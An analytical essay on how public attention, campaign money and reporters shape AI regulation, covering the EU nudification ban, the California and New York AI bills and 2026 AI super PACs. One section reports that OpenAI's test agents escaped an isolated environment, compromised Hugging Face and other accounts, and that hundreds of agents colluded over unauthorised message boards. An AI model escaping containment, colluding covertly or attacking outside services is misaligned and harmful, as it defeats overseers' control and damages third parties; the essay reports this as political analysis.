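Fifteen years after his article on voters, Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that Americans' attention to most domestic problems follows a cycle that has little to do with how bad the problem is. In the "pre-problem" stage, conditions may be at their worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly. They then realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem, as drivers do from the cars that cause smog. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and usually another problem is already drawing their attention. In the final stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though still more than before its discovery. Any institutions the government created along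 the way "almost always persist".

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These problems tend to harm a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, so most people have no personal reason to keep thinking about them. The harm comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. The problems are also unexciting, or become so. Racial tension, for example, stopped being exciting to many viewers once the riots of the 1960s were no longer on television every night.

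Both AI scandals fit this description fairly well. Few people were direct victims, many people like using AI, and the dramatic part was soon over. Human extinction fits less well because it would harm everyone. But nobody suffers from it in the meantime, so there is even less to hold people's attention.

In the monitoring test (pB + s > c), a scandal barely changes B, a citizen's real stake. But news coverage lowers c, outrage raises s, and p may rise while many people are watching. These changes reverse as interest fades, so it matters a great deal whether institutions persist.

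Downs's main example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that still existed when he wrote. Congress replaced it in 1975, but some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, survive.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea more systematically. It recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence, welfare and education, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it.

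This supports Downs's claim that a problem gets more attention after its peak than before its discovery. It is weaker evidence that institutions survive, because abolishing or replacing an agency counts as activity too. Peters and Hogwood pointed out that governments also created more new organisations after the peak, so closures and replacements do not explain the whole increase. But they left housing out of the five areas, although it also peaked in the 1940s. Their table shows 16 changes in housing in the 1930s and an average of about 16 per decade after the peak, so the burst in the 1940s left no lasting increase.

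They also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In seven of 12 policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade, and in four others activity peaked in the next. Governments seem to respond to public concern, but data by decade can't show whether they respond before people lose interest.

### The Grok images and the EU ban

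Tools that undress people in photographs were a problem long before Grok. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) traces their popularity to 2017 and reports hundreds of millions of downloads of pornographic deepfake apps. In 2024, Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, sued over fake images of herself. This was Downs's pre-problem stage, when victims and campaigners were alarmed but most people were not.

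Grok brought the practice to X, one of the world's largest social networks. It contributed to millions of non-consensual sexual images, including some of children, according to Entrevue. One showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. X allowed these images only briefly and stopped long before any new law applied.

The EU approved its ban in May as part of the first revision of its AI Act, and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers services that do too little to prevent such use. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover.

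The scandal probably led to the ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, describes the ban as a response to the outrage over Grok. The timing fits too, since the EU acted within about four months on a problem almost a decade old. But the scandal probably affected when the ban passed more than whether people thought it was needed. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said the European Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with such images, so he decided to target the technology itself. The revision of the AI Act also gave supporters a bill to attach the ban to.

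Each of these politicians had one of about 720 votes in the Parliament and could propose a change to the law, so p was much higher for them than for almost anyone they represented. B may also have been higher, since Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, linked fifty European parliamentarians to pornographic deepfakes. The outraged public did not have to work out what the law should say, because politicians with a strong motive and a real chance of success could do it.

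Enforcement has started badly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU on the first day of the ban. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing regulators to enforce the AI Act, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had appointed none, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission's draft guidelines remain open for comment until 8 January 2027.

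One day is too short to judge any law, but on that day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online has a much larger B than the average citizen, so complaints should continue after public attention to Grok has faded.

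The ban will probably work better against large companies than against the websites. A fine of seven percent of turnover is a serious threat to a company with offices and customers in Europe but means little to an anonymous operator abroad. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make at least the large companies think harder about preventing abuse.

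### The breach of Hugging Face

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face. It later said the models had also got into accounts on four other services, but that it had found no evidence of wider effects there.

New evidence revived the story in August, when it might otherwise have faded as Downs's cycle predicts. On 26 August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an independent assessment based on six days of work at OpenAI by two of its researchers and one from another group, Redwood Research. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them had joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI also published its own report.

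Two weeks later Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and cited METR's findings. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The 18 person-days of work gave him material he could hardly have gathered himself. In the monitoring test, METR lowered his c. A senator investigating a famous company can also expect publicity, which raises s.

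METR's assessment had large gaps. It mainly covered one week in July and did not establish when OpenAI first knew what the agents were doing, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Hawley complained that the assessors could not question the model responsible for 95 percent of the agents' attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details.

Other politicians responded in the same week. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. But Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that Congress has a poor record of turning such concern into law. In 2024,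 a bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, with little result, and a bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly.

OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a company risks little by supporting a law when Congress seldom passes one, and it can still argue over every clause if Congress tries.

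OpenAI also paused some of its training in August, and again more widely in September after a further incident, but it decided for itself when to resume. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI developers, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the scandal did not prompt it.

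No findings from Hawley's investigation seem to have reached the news by early December, though Senate inquiries often take longer than that. He may also run out of time, because he will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027. A Democrat could continue the work, but nobody has to. An agency with a budget and legal duties is much more likely to outlast a change of majority than one senator's inquiry.

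### One story or the whole subject

Researchers could measure attention by counting news articles or internet searches each week. Suppose there were 1,000 articles about the breach in the peak week, and the weekly count halved every two weeks. Twelve weeks after the peak, it would be about 16. But if the weekly count for AI safety in general had risen from 2,000 before the breach to 3,000 by then, attention to the breach would have faded while attention to AI safety grew.

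The evidence on these two scandals is much cruder. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem did not fall back in the three months after OpenAI's disclosure of the breach, but it never rose above 1 percent.

The shift from one story to another is easier to see in Congress. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that lawmakers say they want. Its entries from 24 November to 1 December concern the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Google's treatment of schools that switch off AI for students, and companies that supply the Department of Homeland Security. None concerns the breach. A week of entries is a small sample, and lawmakers may have had nothing new to say about OpenAI.

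Whether the subject also faded depends on how broadly one defines it. Lawmakers were still very interested in the conduct of AI companies and their suppliers, but less interested, at least that week, in whether developers can control the agents they build. A count of every article that mentions AI would not show this change.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) summarises an OECD study of media reports, which found that coverage of several kinds of AI harm grew over a longer period, including synthetic media, child safety, and cyberattacks and fraud. The amount of coverage varied a good deal over time. Both scandals belong to themes that were getting more coverage, which is some reason to doubt that interest disappears with each story, though some of the growth may just reflect more incidents.

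A law can also bring an old story back into the news. The EU ban led to a new round of articles about Grok in December, eleven months after the images appeared, because the ban had a starting date and Agora could count how many websites were still available. Voluntary promises could also renew coverage if they had deadlines and someone checked whether they were kept.

### When a company can afford to wait

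Suppose a developer saves $5 million a month by leaving out a safeguard. A scandal then costs it $20 million in lost business in the first month, and the loss halves each month after that. The losses total about $40 million, which the company recovers from its savings in eight months. If it expects no new law and no new scandal, it can apologise, promise to do better and wait for the losses to shrink.

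A law with an expected penalty of $6 million a month would change the company's decision permanently, even if nobody outside the regulator was paying attention. This is the best argument that short bursts of attention are enough. The public only has to care long enough to get the law passed, and the Grok scandal shows that a law can pass within months.

But the ban on undressing tools was an easy case because the harm was obvious, the victims were sympathetic, and mainstream AI companies can comply at very little cost, since legal nudity is not affected. Strict rules on how developers test their most capable agents could delay products that earn billions of dollars and many people want to use. Downs expected sacrifices of this sort to wear down public enthusiasm.

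By early December, slightly more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Americans had no new legal protection. The EU took about as long to approve its ban, though the comparison is a little unfair to the United States because the EU already had a suitable bill and Congress did not. I think the pessimists are right about the breach so far, because a company will wait unless it expects a penalty, and neither a senator's letter nor a voluntary accord creates one.

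### Whether repeated scandals break the cycle

Repeated scandals could make waiting unprofitable even without a law. In the example, each scandal costs the company $40 million. If one came every four months, the company would save only $20 million between scandals by leaving out the safeguard. Waiting is profitable only if scandals are more than eight months apart. This assumes that the public blames the same company each time and does not get used to the scandals.

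American gun control is a good place to look for such an effect. For *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around?*, Goss and Lacombe collected 5,179 letters about gun laws that four newspapers published between 1930 and 2019. Letters surged after prominent shootings and then fell away, as Downs would expect. But the number of letters in quiet periods grew substantially. In the three quietest years of the 1960s, the newspapers published an average of four such letters a year. The same average was 19 in the 1970s and 1980s, 60 in the 1990s and 104 in the 2010s.

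So repeated events can raise the level that attention falls back to after each surge. Letters are also better evidence of salience than poll answers, because they take some effort to write. But the rise was slow and uneven. The figure fell to 46 in the 2000s, when terrorism drew attention away from gun control, and Congress did not pass a significant gun law until 2022, its first in nearly thirty years.

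Goss and Lacombe did not think shootings alone were enough. Supporters of gun control were also reacting to states that loosened their laws and to growing hostility between the parties, which made each shooting seem like the other side's fault. AI has had less of both. Hawley, a Republican, and Van Hollen, a Democrat, both questioned OpenAI, and opposition to data centers also crosses party lines. Agreement between the parties should make a law easier to pass, but people may lose interest more easily without a rival to blame.

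AI scandals also have less in common with each other than mass shootings do. Someone who was furious about fake nudes in January might see nothing similar in a breach at a company she has never heard of, and the remedy for one does little about the other. The public may see several unrelated stories, each getting attention only briefly, where a specialist sees a run of incidents. Goss and Lacombe's method could eventually settle this for AI by counting the letters people write about controlling AI agents in months when no agent has made the news.

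## Organised money and AI laws, from California's SB 1047 to the 2026 campaigns

Congress passed no AI safety law after the Hugging Face breach, but California enacted two in September 2026. Both deal with independent audits of AI systems, though neither requires developers to be audited. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have required audits. In the two years between that bill and the new laws, AI companies and their investors became some of the largest donors in American elections, though they did not all give to the same side.

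### Who pays and who gains

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. If most people both pay and gain, as with state pensions, the result is "majoritarian" politics. If a few gain at the expense of another few, as when unions and employers fight over labour law, it is "interest-group" politics. If a few gain and everyone else pays a little, it is "client" politics. Client policies tend to pass quietly because nobody loses enough to fight them. American regulators shielded airlines from competition in this way for decades.

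In "entrepreneurial" politics, many people would gain a little from a law and a few would lose a lot. Wilson thought such laws would normally fail, since those who would lose have far more reason to organise than those who would gain. They pass when a policy entrepreneur takes up the cause of the unorganised, often with the help of a scandal or a crisis. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s, helped by the scandal when the press found out that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him.

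A law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones, seems to be a case of entrepreneurial politics. Suppose it cost five developers $40 million a year each and was worth $2 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $680 million a year, and the developers would lose $200 million. But each developer would be willing to hire lobbyists to avoid losing $40 million, while $2 is too little to make most people write to a senator.

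In the monitoring test (pB + s > c), a policy entrepreneur has an unusually high chance of affecting the outcome (p) and an unusually large personal reward (s). One of California's 40 state senators can introduce a bill herself, and if it makes her well known, she may move up to Congress even if the bill fails.

### What the states required of developers

California and New York made four attempts at such laws between 2024 and 2026, and the duties became lighter after the first.

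| Bill | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers submit safety plans, undergo independent audits and accept liability for harms | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Law in 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | In force from January 2027 |
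| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Auditors register and stay independent; developers need not hire them | Law in 2026 |

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that dropped a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue a developer before its model had caused harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill because it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

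A poll commissioned by one of the bill's sponsors found that more than three-quarters of Californians wanted companies to test AI models for safety. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, fewer than a third of respondents supported it after being told that it would create a new regulator and could expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. Hardly anyone in either poll can have read the bill, so respondents were mostly reacting to the descriptions they were given.

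After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose recommendations shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) describes it as a compromise. Major companies opposed this bill too, but Anthropic and some academic and public-interest groups endorsed it. Wiener left out compulsory audits and the new liability, and he included a fund for public computing, which appealed to people who want AI to develop faster.

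SB 53 mostly gives outsiders information. It requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified incidents and protect employees who reveal serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These duties lower c for a journalist who wants to know what a company has promised, and for an employee who might otherwise lose her job for speaking up. They raise p less, because an outsider who finds a framework inadequate can criticise it but can't make the company improve it.

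The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to remove this ban and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

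SB 813 changed more than any of the others. According to the law firm Pillsbury, private bodies would have certified AI models under the 2025 version, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits. That version was closer to client politics, because developers stood to gain legal protection. By January 2026 the bill included a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists a group called Fathom as the bill's sponsor.

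On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and the provisions for the state to write safety standards. They also made clear that no developer has to hire an auditor. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill as premature. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 within a week, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that a crisis helps the unorganised side, because legislators weakened the bill a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, while the scandal was still in the news. The breach may have helped SB 813 to pass, but it did not save the commission. In both 2024 and 2026, the industry's opponents lost a proposed public body with ongoing duties. Companies have good reason to fight such a body, since it would keep working after the public lost interest. Saving money may also have been a reason.

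AB 1405, the companion law, sets strict rules for auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or use staff who were responsible for the same matters at the client within the previous year. If a developer volunteers for an audit under SB 813, the audit may help it in a lawsuit, because the law makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That is a selective incentive of the kind Olson described, though nobody yet knows how much the audit would help in court.

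Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom issued an order that brought some of their deadlines forward. It also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing auditors inside frontier AI companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The order shows more urgency than the laws do, but its request for recommendations doesn't require developers to admit auditors.

### Attempts to override the states

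Many AI companies would prefer a single federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state laws. This looks like client politics in Wilson's scheme, because developers would avoid the cost of following different rules in different states, while the residents of those states would each lose a little protection. On that scheme, such a law should have passed without much notice.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. One reason is that the harm from the moratorium was less diffuse than it looked. It would have taken power away from governors and state legislators, who are well organised and know how to reach a senator. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also rallied conservatives against what he called a giveaway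 to Silicon Valley. The margin overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium, however. Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws without a vote in Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws and withheld some broadband money from states with laws it called "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement claiming that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's.

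These measures had some effect even without a new statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". In Utah, a bill with duties like those in SB 53 cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the trade group CCIA.

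The Utah bill's author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and a good example of a policy entrepreneur. Four months after the White House letter, he beat a sitting state senator from his own party with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result shows that he could oppose his party's president on AI and still win, but not that voters rewarded him for the bill, because the campaign was about more than AI.

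Industry groups also argue that pre-emption would benefit everyone. CCIA estimated that it would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would bring in more tax. CCIA's economist based the estimate on his own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If he is right, citizens would also gain from the policy developers favour, but that gain would be spread as thinly as the benefits of safety.

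Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked on a compromise in the House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft in June. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover largely the same subjects.

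The Democrats' victory in the midterms changed the negotiations. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

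National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) judges that Congress is now "far less likely" to override state laws. But Democrats have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The executive order and the task force remain in place. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia and the head of the privacy group EPIC doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. CCIA's chief executive expected some movement but questioned how far it would go (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). For now, states can keep making their own rules but risk a federal lawsuit.

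### The campaign funds

Most of the AI money in the midterms went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, raised much of its money from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, and from venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules and opposes pre-emption, formed a few months later to counter it. Scripps News (2026) found that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

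According to Bloomberg's post-election count (NDTV Profit, 2026), Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

Spending like this can easily pass the monitoring test. If strict rules would cost a group of investors $2 billion, $54 million is worth spending if it makes those rules at least 2.7 percentage points less likely. The donors don't need to be confident of success or to have everyone who benefits contribute. Early in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Leading the Future was the industry's main voice in the midterms, while Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft kept to ordinary corporate donations. Any company that prefers light rules gains from the campaign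 whether or not it pays. Olson would have called this a privileged group, in which a few members gain enough to pay for everyone.

Voters saw little of the argument about AI. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that did well in 2024 by running ads on subjects voters already cared about. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online ad campaigns. Leading the Future's network supported both a Utah Democrat and a Texas Republican. One ad praised the Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another called the Republican a "MAGA warrior". Ads on the other side could be just as vague about AI. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her.

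It was also hard to find out who was paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Public First has taken millions of dollars from anonymous donors. In the monitoring test, secrecy raises c for a voter who wants to know why an unfamiliar group is praising her congressman, though few voters would have spent much time on that question even without it.

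### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its first target. It ran ads attacking his past work for Palantir, a software company that has contracts with US immigration authorities. Bores said he had left the company over its immigration work. One of Palantir's founders was among Leading the Future's donors, which suggests that the group did not oppose Bores because of immigration.

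Bores lost in June, although Bloomberg put the spending at $15 million for him and $8 million against him. Those figures leave out a super PAC supported by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, which spent $10 million on the winner, Micah Lasher, according to HR NEWS (2026). With that included, Bores's opponents had $18 million in outside help, more than he had, so his loss is weak evidence that money for the public's side achieved nothing. Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring congressman. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he led Bores by 39.1 percent to 35.

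Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* for The Intercept, found from Federal Election Commission records that the two AI networks spent a combined $21.3 million on Bores, slightly less than Bloomberg's tally of $23 million. Bloomberg relied partly on the groups' own figures, which may include spending missing from the records.

Leading the Future won, but its victory also mobilised people who wanted stricter rules, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Those employees had far more influence over him than the average voter did, and complaining to a colleague takes little effort. Bores said the attacks had helped to draw attention to AI. Having lost, he had a motive to say so, but Brockman's decision suggests that he was partly right.

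### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent, but these rates don't measure how many results each group's money changed. A fund might support 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 30 percent chance. About 41 of the 48 would win even if the fund's money made no difference. Another fund might support 17 candidates who would each have had a 40 percent chance without it. If ten win instead of the expected seven, that fund has probably changed more results despite its lower win rate.

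Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. According to Sledge's analysis, published on 29 October, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of it on competitive races, and had $34 million left. One of its few large general-election expenditures was more than $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost.

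Critics of the industry told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. That may be part of the explanation, but Public First, which was on the popular side, retreated further, spending only $1.1 million on the general election by the same date. Primaries may be better value because fewer people vote in them, and in a safe seat the primary winner almost always goes to Congress. A Montana Republican who lost his primary by 30 points told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026) that he could not compete with $877,000 of ads for his opponent.

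Electing a candidate also doesn't guarantee the AI policy that donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Donalds still counts as a win, as does Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the anti-MAGA ad, who now wants federal guardrails.

Some influence doesn't show up in election results. Suppose 30 state legislators are considering a bill like the RAISE Act, and ten of them give up after seeing what happened to Bores. Leading the Future would have stopped ten bills for $8 million without spending anything on those ten legislators. Fairshake seems to have had this effect. It supported the winner in 52 of 61 races in 2024, the same 85 percent, and a lobbyist for stricter AI rules said early in 2026 that members of both parties were "scared" of a repeat. By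 November, another supporter of regulation thought members feared the voters more.

Public First needs 60 senators, a House majority and a willing president to get a federal law, while Leading the Future can block one with 41 senators. The same money is therefore more likely to change the outcome when it is spent on blocking a law. This advantage is smaller in the states, where most legislatures can pass a law by simple majority, which helps to explain why pre-emption matters so much to the industry.

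A fairer test would compare each fund's candidates with similar members who received no money. If the members whom Leading the Future supported became less likely to sponsor safety bills, and the others did not, the money probably had an effect. Nobody can run this test on the 2026 candidates yet, because the new Congress has not met.

### Anthropic as ally or rival

The AI industry split over regulation, whereas Wilson's scheme treats an industry as a single group that bears the costs. One developer paid for much of the campaign on behalf of the people who would benefit. That turned entrepreneurial politics into something more like interest-group politics, with wealthy donors on each side. The public got an organised advocate even though most citizens contributed nothing, so its free-rider problem remained.

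The kinder reading is that Anthropic is an ally of the public. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and before Public First existed it supported stricter rules that would also bind Anthropic itself. When it gave millions of dollars to Public First's nonprofit arm, it barred the group from spending the money on elections. This condition is weaker than it appears, because paying for the group's other work leaves more of its remaining money for campaigns, but a company interested only in defeating candidates would not have set it.

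The less kind reading is that Anthropic is using the law against its competitors. Rules on safety frameworks and incident reports cost least for a company that already has them. Public First also wants limits on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese developers. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in the 1980s. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans let them sell more.

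The usual form of this argument is weak for the laws that have passed. If reporting incidents costs Anthropic $5 million a year and a competitor $25 million, the difference hardly matters to companies whose products earn billions. Anthropic could gain more from its reputation, since a company that campaigns for safety may recruit researchers and win cautious customers more easily. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026.

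OpenAI isn't clearly on the side of light regulation either. It supported California's two audit laws and mandatory national rules while its president was financing the campaign for light regulation. The company says it is independent of the political groups. The California laws it supported don't require it to do anything.

Anthropic's motive makes little difference to a citizen who wants incident reports, because she gets the same reports either way. It matters when her interests differ from Anthropic's. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, including weaker powers for the state to act before harm had occurred, and later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both a company protecting itself and an ally who thought the original bill too rigid would have asked for these changes. A clearer test would be a rule that hurts Anthropic more than its rivals,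 or a bill that Anthropic opposes and most voters want. Public First would be acting as the public's delegate if it campaigned for such a bill, but citizens would probably not notice if it stayed silent. Diamond identified this problem with anyone who monitors on behalf of others. Charitable foundations that pay for other campaign groups have different interests from a developer's, and could fund some of the campaigns that Public First avoids.

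### When governments ask the public

Governments can also ask citizens directly instead of hearing from whoever can afford a campaign. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions, about one for every 52,000 people; Colombia received 73, about one for every 700,000; and the United States received 326, about one for every million.

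Rational apathy would predict numbers like these, but most people probably never knew they could comment. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond in early 2024, and one respondent had trouble finding the document they were meant to discuss. The United States announced its consultation in an official journal and a few speeches in Washington. Its notice, on whether developers should let anyone download their most powerful models, contained nine main questions and 52 smaller ones. At $45 an hour, someone who spent three hours answering a few of them would give up $135 worth of time. A lobbyist's employer would pay her to answer all 52.

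Even so, individuals sent 74 percent of the American responses and firms only 9 percent. In Colombia, more than half came from academia, and the figures list only one comment from an individual.

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The American agency said it had listened but didn't show how the comments had influenced its report. Australia also held public meetings and explained which concerns had led it to set up a temporary expert group. Calling Australia unresponsive seems harsh, though the group lasted only until September 2024.

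The American case is less clear than the verdict suggests. Anonymous contributors strongly favoured openly available models, and the agency's report recommended against restricting them for now. The comments may have influenced that advice, or the agency may have agreed with them already. A person deciding whether to answer the next consultation can't tell which, so she can't estimate p, the chance that her response would matter. Publishing the changes that each set of comments brought about would take an agency a few days and would show her whether spending three hours on a response had any chance of making a difference.

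## Reporters: OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's chatbot rules

People who would never spend three hours answering a government consultation may still spend three minutes on a news story about an AI company, because a reporter has already done the reading. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised within a day. In August 2025, the news agency Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta had begun deleting rules before the story appeared.

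Reporters can have a much higher p in the monitoring test (pB + s > c) than their readers. But reporters need to be paid, and most people who benefit from an investigation don't pay for it.

### What an investigation costs and who gains

The Stanford economist James Hamilton studied this problem in his book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). In an article for Nieman Reports based on the book, he worked out the costs and benefits of a Washington Post series about police shootings in Washington, D.C. At least nine people worked on the series over about eight months, and Hamilton put the cost at $487,000. The team found that the city's officers shot and killed more people per resident than police in other large American cities. The police chief tightened the rules on shooting and added training, and deaths fell from 12 in 1998 to four in 1999.

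Hamilton valued the eight deaths averted at $9.2 million each, or $73.6 million in total. Subtracting about $4.2 million for the extra training left $69.4 million, or more than $140 for every dollar the Post had spent.

This credits the series with the whole fall, some of which might have happened anyway after an unusually bad year. But even if the series prevented only one death, the benefit was about ten times the cost. Hamilton also chose a series that won a Pulitzer Prize, whereas many investigations change nothing. If nine others had each cost as much and achieved nothing, the ten together would have returned about $14 per dollar.

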